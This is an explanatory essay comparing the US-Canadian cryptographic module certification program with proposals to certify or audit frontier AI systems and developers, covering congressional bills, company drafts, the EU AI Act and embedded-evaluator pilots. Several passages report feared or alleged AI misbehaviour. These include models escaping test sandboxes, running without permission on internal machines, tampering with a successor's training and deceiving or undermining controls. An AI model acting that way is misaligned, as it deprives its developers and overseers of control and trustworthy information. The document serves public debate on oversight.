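# What the Cryptographic Module Validation Program suggests for certifying AI systems before deployment

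## What the program is and how a module passes through it

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) is a certification program that the US and Canadian governments run together through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Commerce Department, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Private laboratories test cryptographic products against a public standard, and the two governments review the laboratories' reports. A product that passes receives a numbered certificate and a place on a public list.

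A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware, inside a defined boundary, that encrypts data, signs documents, handles secret keys or does similar work. It can be a complete product or one component of a larger one. The chip in a national identity card, for example, holds a secret key, which is in effect a very large number, and uses it to prove the cardholder's identity to a tax office or a vehicle registry. Anyone who works out the key can pose as the cardholder.

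A digital identity card with a weak secret key works at the tax office just like one with a strong key, so the cardholder can't tell from daily use whether an outsider could work out the key. In 2013, researchers found security problems in thousands of Taiwan's digital identity cards and broke secret keys stored on them, according to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, a NIST bulletin edited by Vassilev, Feldman and Witte (2014). A human error in the factory had left the cards running outside the mode that had passed validation. By NIST's account, cards running in the validated mode worked properly. Buyers could not tell the two kinds of card apart by using them, and a government department that buys ten thousand encrypted drives faces the same problem.

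### Why the two governments set it up

The two governments announced the program on 17 July 1995. Until then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office assessed encryption products for itself, with no standardized requirements. Every office needed some expertise in how manufacturers build cryptographic equipment, and vendors had to support a separate evaluation by each office. Under the program, a vendor could go through testing once and every agency could rely on the result. The original Canadian partner was the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The Centre for Cyber Security fills that role today.

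The standard is slightly older than the program. A working group from government and industry wrote Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-1, which NIST published in 1994. The group divided the subject into 11 areas and set four levels of security in each, because a module could protect anything from low-value administrative data to a million-dollar transfer or information on which lives depend, and could sit in a guarded building or a completely unprotected place. The levels let buyers with modest needs avoid paying for the strictest protection.

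FIPS 140-2 replaced that standard in 2001. FIPS 140-3, the current version, took effect in September 2019 and adopts an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. In the Federal Register (2019), the US government's official journal, NIST explained that companies now build, market and use commercial cryptography globally, and that US law directs agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards where they can. The revision was slow. NIST reviewed FIPS 140-2 after five years, but those involved reached no consensus on a successor until a new edition of the international standard came out in 2012, and FIPS 140-3 took effect seven years later.

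### Who does what

The program depends on keeping accreditation, testing and validation separate. Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory is competent to test; it does not assess any product. Testing is the laboratory's examination of a particular module. Validation is the governments' decision that the tested module meets the standard; a laboratory can only recommend it.

Four parties take part in the program. The vendor designs and produces the module and defines its boundary, which determines what the laboratory will examine. The vendor also supplies the material for a public document called the security policy, which buyers can read to judge whether the module suits a particular use. When the module is ready, the vendor takes it to an accredited laboratory of its choice.

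The laboratory tests the module and writes a report. It may not test a module that it helped design or build, or one in which it has a financial interest.

NIST and the Canadian centre, which together form the validation authority, review the report, question the laboratory, issue the certificate, and add the module to the public list. They also help accredit the laboratories.

The user, typically a government department, specifies what it needs and buys it. Its part in the program is small but easy to get wrong. The authority validates specific versions of a module, so the buyer has to check that the version it is buying is on the list. Vassilev and colleagues add that the buyer must also set the module up as its security policy directs, or lose the benefit of the validation. The Taiwanese cards lost that benefit because they were not set up as directed.

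### From contract to certificate

The process begins when the vendor hires a laboratory under a private contract. The vendor hands over the documentation and either delivers the module or prepares it for testing at the vendor's site. The vendor can also choose to have the module named on a public list of implementations under test, but being listed does not mean the module will pass, and the listing lapses after 18 months.

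The laboratory then checks the module against the standard one requirement at a time, reviewing documentation and source code and testing the module itself. When it finds a failure, it tells the vendor, who must correct the fault and resubmit the module or its paperwork. Vendors therefore fix many faults before any government official sees a report. The laboratory has reason to be strict, since it faces penalties if it sends the authority a module that does not conform.

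After testing, the laboratory submits the full set of documents with a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process*, a web page last updated in April 2026, describes the next steps. NIST charges a fee for some kinds of submission to recover its costs, and it waits for payment before processing them further. Officials then do a quick, targeted check of the report, called triage. If they find problems, they return the report to the laboratory for correction.

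The file then waits until reviewers are free, a stage called "pending review" on the current page and "review pending" in the 2025 manual. New and substantially updated modules wait in a single line, first come, first served. For example, Intel's FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module was waiting for review on 7 June 2025 and stayed at that stage for 250 days, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which follows the module through dated copies of NIST's public list.

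During the review, officials read the submission and combine their comments into one set for the laboratory. They work from documents, and the laboratory does any further testing they want. The Intel module spent 50 days at this stage.

In the next stage, coordination, the laboratory receives the reviewers' written comments, consults the vendor where necessary, carries out any further tests, revises the documents and sends back a complete new package. The reviewers reply with more comments or with approval, and this repeats until they have no comments left. Extra rounds can cost the laboratory a further fee. If the laboratory has not answered within 90 days, the authority puts the module on hold. If it still has not answered after 180 days and has given no justification, the authority drops the module from the queue and the vendor has to make a new submission. For the Intel module, the laboratory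 took 40 days over the comments and the authority took one day over the reply.

In finalization, the authority and the laboratory check that the agreed changes have been made and that the vendor and module details are accurate. If a problem remains, the file goes back to coordination. Otherwise, the module receives its certificate number and an entry in the public database, which gives the validated version and the configuration that the laboratory tested. At the end of each month, the two governments sign a consolidated list of that month's certificates. The Intel module reached finalization on 14 May 2026, 341 days after it first appeared on the list, not counting the laboratory testing that came before.

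NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 counted 181 modules, nine of them unnamed because vendors may keep their names off the list. Of the 172 named modules, 13 were waiting for a review to begin, 69 were under review, and 71 were in coordination, the stage for correspondence over comments. In 52 of those 71 cases, the laboratory had to act next, so waiting for government reviewers does not explain all of the delay. NIST (2025) nonetheless describes the process as "heavily manual" in a draft report on automating it.

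### What gives the certificate force

The obligation to use validated cryptography falls on the buyer, and only if the buyer is a US federal agency. The program does not forbid companies to sell unvalidated cryptography, and private firms may buy it. For agencies, NIST summarizes the rule as "if cryptography is required, then it must be validated." It tells them that data protected by unvalidated cryptography counts as "unprotected plaintext", as though nobody had encrypted it. An agency that is required to encrypt data and uses an unvalidated module has therefore officially failed to meet the requirement, however good the module is.

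Vassilev and colleagues explain that the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 removed the statutory provision for waiving this rule, which made validation mandatory for federal purchases. NIST also applies the standard to modules that contractors operate on an agency's behalf, so a company hosting federal data needs validated cryptography too.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security only recommends that system architects use validated products, although it too regards unvalidated cryptography as equivalent to plaintext. Elsewhere adoption is voluntary but widespread. U.S. federal purchasing created a market for validated modules, and buyers who were not required to use them joined it. By 2014 other industries and many state and local governments had adopted the standard, and Vassilev and colleagues called it the de facto international standard in countries such as Japan and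 Korea.

Because the certificate is worth money, vendors have a motive to imply that they hold one. The Canadian centre has published its opinion of eight claims that appear in marketing material. It accepts only the one that cites a certificate number. The seven it rejects include "designed for compliance" and a claim that a module "has been independently reviewed and tested to comply". Outside testing is therefore not enough, even when the claim of testing is true. The governments must also have approved the module, a decision that a buyer can look up.

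The certificate also covers less than buyers may suppose. A company can advertise that its product contains a validated module, but it cannot call the product itself validated, and NIST warns that there is no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. The Canadian centre makes a broader claim, telling buyers that a validated product "ensures the vendor implemented the product correctly". NIST's narrower wording fits the process better, since the laboratory examines only what lies inside the boundary. The standard also has no requirements for a vendor's supply chain, reliability or ownership, and NIST's *Validated Modules*, the guide for people who search the list, leaves those questions to the buyer.

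In late November 2026, NIST listed 771 active certificates, the ones valid for new purchases. The newest, dated 26 November, was number 5605, for a Google encryption and compression engine. That number is much higher than 771 because certificates age, and most of those issued since 1995 are no longer active. Recent certificates cover a password manager's software, a postal meter's security device, police radios, solid-state drives and the cryptographic code in Apple and Samsung phones.

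### The AI system in the comparison

One certificate from July 2026 covers the cryptography in Nvidia's H100, a processor that many companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The certificate gives no information about the behavior of any AI model that runs on the chip, and the program has no procedure for judging that behavior. Using the program as a pattern for AI therefore means drawing an inference from one field to another, and it has to begin with deciding what an AI certificate would certify.

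In this comparison, an AI system has five parts. The model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. The instructions are the standing text that a developer or customer gives the model before any user's request. The tools are whatever the model can act through, such as a web browser, a program for running code or an email account. The safeguards are the measures meant to prevent harmful use or behavior, including training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting who has access. Hosting is the service and computers that run the system, and the operator's power to monitor or change it.

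A narrower definition that covered only the weights would be easier to test, but it would miss risks that depend on the rest of the system. A model that can send email and run code poses different risks from one that can only answer questions, and the same weights are more dangerous in a service without filters than in one with them. A certificate for the weights alone would not cover the rest of the system, much as a CMVP certificate covers a module but not the product that contains it. Under the wider definition, however, a developer can change any of the five parts separately, and each change raises the question of whether the tested system is still the one in use.

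The first question is whether independent laboratories could test such a system against a public standard before its release, with a government authority reviewing their reports and issuing the certificates. The second is which parts of the CMVP would help them do this.

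## The case for certifying each AI system before release

The argument for certification before release starts from the fact that people can use a product every day without learning whether it is safe, as the Taiwanese identity cards illustrated. A hospital that tries an AI system for a month will learn how well it drafts letters and summarizes records, but not whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon or would itself break into another company's network partway through a long task, because nobody at the hospital will put it in those situations.

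In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups made a similar complaint in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter (ARI, 2026). They wrote that outsiders, including Congress, lack "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" and cannot tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. They argued that voluntary disclosure would not fix this because it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent evaluation.

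A developer can see far more of its AI system than its customers can, but it makes its money by releasing the system. Jason Green-Lowe, who headed an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, said that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully", and that leading developers had acknowledged this. The blogger thezvi quoted the remark in *RTFB* while reviewing a model law that the group had written. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that Congress had already left technology companies to regulate themselves over social media, and had failed (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, objects that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline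 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Without compulsory certification, careful developers are also at a disadvantage. Suppose one company spends three months looking for dangerous behavior and fixing what it finds, while a rival spends a week and publishes an equally confident report. Customers cannot tell the two reports apart, so the careful company has paid for the tests and lost three months of sales. A compulsory certificate would put both companies through the same examination before either could sell. The CMVP already does not accept a vendor's own claims as sufficient evidence.

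Supporters want each AI system examined before release because some harm is permanent. With most products, the law can wait until harm occurs. A carmaker, for example, can recall a faulty model and compensate the people it injured. The FRONTIER Act, one of three AI bills now before Congress, deals with larger events. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July 2026 version defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Compensation is a poor remedy for harm on that scale, and a recall may not be possible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, it cannot get the copies back.

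This reasoning implies that a model should be examined well before it is released to customers. Jacobs's complaint is about models that escaped from test environments, and a company's own staff may use a new model long before any customer does. Certification required only for customer access would come too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use.

Certification would also save buyers from duplicating each other's evaluations. A school district, an insurer and a ministry considering the same AI system must now each read the developer's report and run whatever trials they can afford, as government offices buying encryption did before the CMVP. If an authority certified a named version, all of them could look up one public entry, and so could a journalist or a court. This argument is an inference from the CMVP. Jacobs, Schiff and the coalition argue from danger to the public and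 rely little on convenience for buyers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) comes closer, arguing that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith" when they need verifiable evidence.

Supporters can also point out that the US government already holds models back. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed what amounted to limits on the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and requested a temporary delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A developer cannot prepare for such a restriction the way it could for a test with published requirements, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treated two companies alike. If the government is going to decide which models are released, a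 public standard and a signed decision would at least let people see how it decided.

### Who asks for it

Members of both parties have backed some form of this position. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an evaluation program inside the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit any system above a set threshold of computing power for government testing before putting it on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. They wanted agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for "sandbox evasion", in which a model escapes the sealed environment where developers test it (Johnson, 2026, *Senators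 press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

Outside testing has wider support than certification. The coalition's letter and the senators' appeal both call for standards and independent examination, but a government could provide these without approving any particular version. The coalition also wants evaluations of "AI development" as well as of models, which leads toward audits of the developer. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* likewise calls for a mechanism to check that both "specific systems" and a laboratory's general practices are safe. People who agree that companies should not evaluate their own work can therefore still disagree about what outside examiners should assess and whether release should wait for the results.

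### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

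The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to certification in the CMVP's sense. Independent verification organizations would do the testing under the new regulator's system of evaluations, and a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The approval would have far more force than a CMVP certificate, because a company can still sell an uncertified encryption module to everyone except federal customers.

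The SAFE AI Act comes from Jacobs and two colleagues, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. To address harm before release, the draft would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before either staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues describe the Secretary's role as a power to block, however, whereas MONITOR requires approval. Under a power to block, a model can go ahead if officials are too slow or undecided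 to act.

Using government testers departs from the CMVP, which leaves testing to private laboratories. ARI argues that the government has to supply the checks at first because an independent private market for checking AI systems does not yet exist and will take time to grow. The government could later hand the work to private firms it has approved.

The SAFE draft also covers matters that no product certificate could. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST, could require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three but think its biggest problem is timing. The Secretary would gain emergency powers almost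 immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, negotiated an earlier discussion draft with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to LawAI, Trahan has written that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities was a reason to support it. The two then produced the July version of FRONTIER. Trahan's later revision omits Obernolte's name and drops the July provision that barred states from adding certain rules of their own.

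The July version would require "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the government. The verifier would continually assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance and risk controls were adequate. This is closer to an audit of the company than to a test of one product. A smaller company could build a dangerous model without hiring a verifier, although it would still have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it.

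The verifier's benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A laboratory testing an encryption module does not weigh the module's usefulness against its security flaws. An AI verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, sees an advantage in this looseness. It praises FRONTIER for setting one public standard without writing a single testing method into law, and for letting the government revoke the license of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

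Under FRONTIER, a developer can release a model before anyone has finished assessing it. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The burden is therefore on the government, whereas in the CMVP the vendor has to show that a module meets the standard, and the module has no certificate while it is in the queue.

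### What two developers have proposed

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

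Those figures are nearly the same as FRONTIER's, but the two bills differ more on who may evaluate models and how the government can block them. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government would have to prove the imminent risk to a court before it could block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. FRONTIER lets the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks it would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies", and the company has promised to rewrite one part, the wording that would override state laws. The draft supports independent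 testing but not certification, because developers could release a model without waiting for an evaluation.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation comes closest to the CMVP's purchasing rule. It includes a "procurement gate", a condition on what the federal government buys, alongside severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. Like the CMVP, a gate of this kind would still let a developer release its system to other customers. In a marked-up copy of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist", including the evaluation methods themselves. Federal buyers can require a CMVP certificate only because laboratories already have a standard to test against.

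### What the European Union has enacted

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires providers to complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk AI system on the market. The high-risk category depends on use, and includes systems used to sort job applicants or judge whether someone qualifies for a loan, as well as AI in certain products that other EU safety laws regulate. Providers of general-purpose models like those the US bills address have separate duties, and the Act does not require them to get a certificate before release.

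For most of the listed uses, the provider performs the required pre-release assessment itself. Under Article 43 of the Act, it checks its own quality management, technical documentation and design process against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess mainly biometric systems such as face recognition, and even there a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards can choose to assess itself. AI inside a regulated product generally goes through that product's existing approval procedure, which may involve an outside body. A vendor that only assessed its own encryption module would lack the validation that US federal buyers require.

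These European rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but on 7 May negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. AI Central (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards. The CMVP's testing program began only after its standard was written. A US bill that sets a date for compulsory testing before the tests are written risks a similar delay.

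### The CMVP's elements and their nearest counterparts

The pairings below are inferences from cryptography to AI and do not come from the sponsors of the proposals. Entries for FRONTIER refer to the July version.

| CMVP element | Nearest counterpart for AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (FIPS 140-3) | Government-set safety standards in the SAFE draft; FRONTIER's weighing of benefit against risk | The SAFE standards do not exist yet; FRONTIER's benchmark is a judgment, with no set tests |
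| Accredited private laboratory | Verification organizations in MONITOR and FRONTIER | SAFE uses government testers; Anthropic's evaluators need no license; most EU providers test their own systems |
| Validation authority | New Commerce Department regulator in the three US bills | Only MONITOR makes every release wait for approval; no second government shares the decision |
| Certificate for a named version | MONITOR's approval; the EU declaration of conformity | The provider usually signs the EU declaration; FRONTIER's public registry lists developers, not models |
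| Re-validation after a change | FRONTIER's new public report for a substantially modified model; a new EU assessment after a substantial change | FRONTIER requires a report from the developer, with no outside retest before release |
| Purchasing rule | OpenAI's procurement gate | The evaluation methods that the gate needs do not exist; the three US bills regulate developers, not buyers |

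## The case for auditing the developer instead of the system

Certification proposals such as MONITOR would assess whether an individual AI system is fit for release. Some researchers propose that outsiders audit the developer instead. A developer has many models at once, changes them constantly, and lets its staff use some before customers can. The auditors would examine how well the company guards its models, what its staff use them for, who decides that a model is ready, and whether the company's public statements about safety are true. The audit would continue for as long as the company kept building models.

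Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test can miss some of the worst dangers, which may arise while a company is using the model internally. The model might start running without permission on the company's own computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

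A certification law could address part of this argument by moving the test earlier, as the SAFE draft would. But no test of a model, however early, would show whether the company's monitoring works or whether anyone acts on its alarms.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this position in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for Apollo Research and other organizations that assess AI companies, so they are partly describing the future of their own profession. They define an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a chatbot through its public website would not count.

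The audits would cover companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly those that keep their weights private. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, and information security, including theft of weights. They would also look at harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues leave out slower effects on society, such as workers losing skills they no longer practice.

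The main reason given for examining the whole company is the risk of an abstraction error, which means mistaking a sound conclusion about one part for a conclusion about the whole. An auditor might find the company's best-known chatbot well controlled but never see an internal tool with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter after the test without changing the weights. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat might still contribute to harm inside software that links many steps together. Strong protection on the public service is of little use if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded data center and run them without filters.

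Certifying the whole AI system instead of just the weights could address some of these errors, but it would not cover the internal tool, because the company would never have submitted it. In the CMVP, too, the vendor chooses what to submit and where to draw the module's boundary.

Auditors of a developer would examine its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. An auditor who knows how much computing power the developer has and how it was used can notice a large training run that the developer did not disclose. Interviews and records of past decisions can show whether the developer follows its written rules when a deadline is close.

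### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These are easy to confuse with the four FIPS 140 security levels for cryptographic modules, which rise with the strength of a module's protection. A higher AAL means that the auditors have better grounds for their conclusion, even if they conclude that the company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
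|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | More of the workings of key systems; computing records, safety documents and past decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
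| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but take most of the company's statements on trust. After three weeks, they might conclude that they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, check that the model they tested is the one customers use, and compare release checklists with what staff tell them. They could then confirm that the company followed its own rules for a particular release.

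AAL-3 auditors would watch training runs and releases as they happened. AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company was trying to cheat. In the paper's example, AAL-4 audits would be used to check an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 the authors expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They call their cost figures very uncertain.

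### Why the paper prefers audits to a one-time certificate

Brundage and colleagues do not reject product certification, and some of the industries they draw lessons from depend on it. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, shows that companies will voluntarily pay for a certificate if customers avoid products without one. Aviation regulators approve aircraft designs in advance, but the industry must also report incidents. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on regulators who left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

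The paper's closest model is financial auditing, in which accountants read highly confidential records, verify particular statements, and examine the internal controls that produced them. The paper also warns that auditors failed to prevent catastrophe at Enron and Wirecard, and that the public still tends to believe a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise less than that.

They object to certificates that stay the same while the system changes, because they argue that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", in which the certificate names the model version, safety settings and form of release it depends on, and would be flagged or downgraded when one of these changes materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents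 when they happen, and leave the fastest changes to automated monitoring. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

The paper also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defense. Like OpenAI's procurement gate, this requirement would not apply to developers that do not sell to governments.

### What Anthropic lets METR see

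METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done much of the early work of this kind. Brundage and colleagues count its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. A few months later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models.

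In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving METR this access. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

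Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR had by then been working inside the company for two months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

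METR also checked the company's own account of the risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence for auditing developers, since a laboratory that tested only a finished model could hardly have measured how fast the company was improving its models or judged its risk report.

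The public, however, can check very little of the work. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. When Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In the CMVP, government officials review the laboratory's full report before they sign anything, but Byrne's committee has to rely on METR's word.

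Before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR's disagreement over the threshold suggests that the arrangement can produce findings a company would not choose to publish. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission, whereas a bank cannot remove its government supervisors.

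### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI announced a more limited program on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has a separate task.

According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing or internal use. METR will look for unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the computations inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work.

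Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

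Another of the terms is a bigger problem for the case for auditing. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Internal use is one of the main reasons to examine a developer instead of its products, but in this case the public will learn only about the products.

Apollo's terms restrict it differently, Mowshowitz reports. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

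Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access that same month. Transluce says the access it received was "not comparable", and safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On the AAL scale, Transluce's six weeks would probably count as limited assurance. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of the moderate level, such as internal computing data and staff interviews, but covered a narrower subject than a full AAL-2 audit.

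The two companies' terms differ because each negotiated its own. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

### A certificate for the management system

A company can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages AI. ISO and IEC, which also publish the standard behind FIPS 140-3, released ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to control its work on AI.

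To meet the standard, an organization must adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for carrying it out, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It must also choose measures to address those risks, keep records, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body reviews the documents and interviews staff to see whether the procedures are in use. The certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks.

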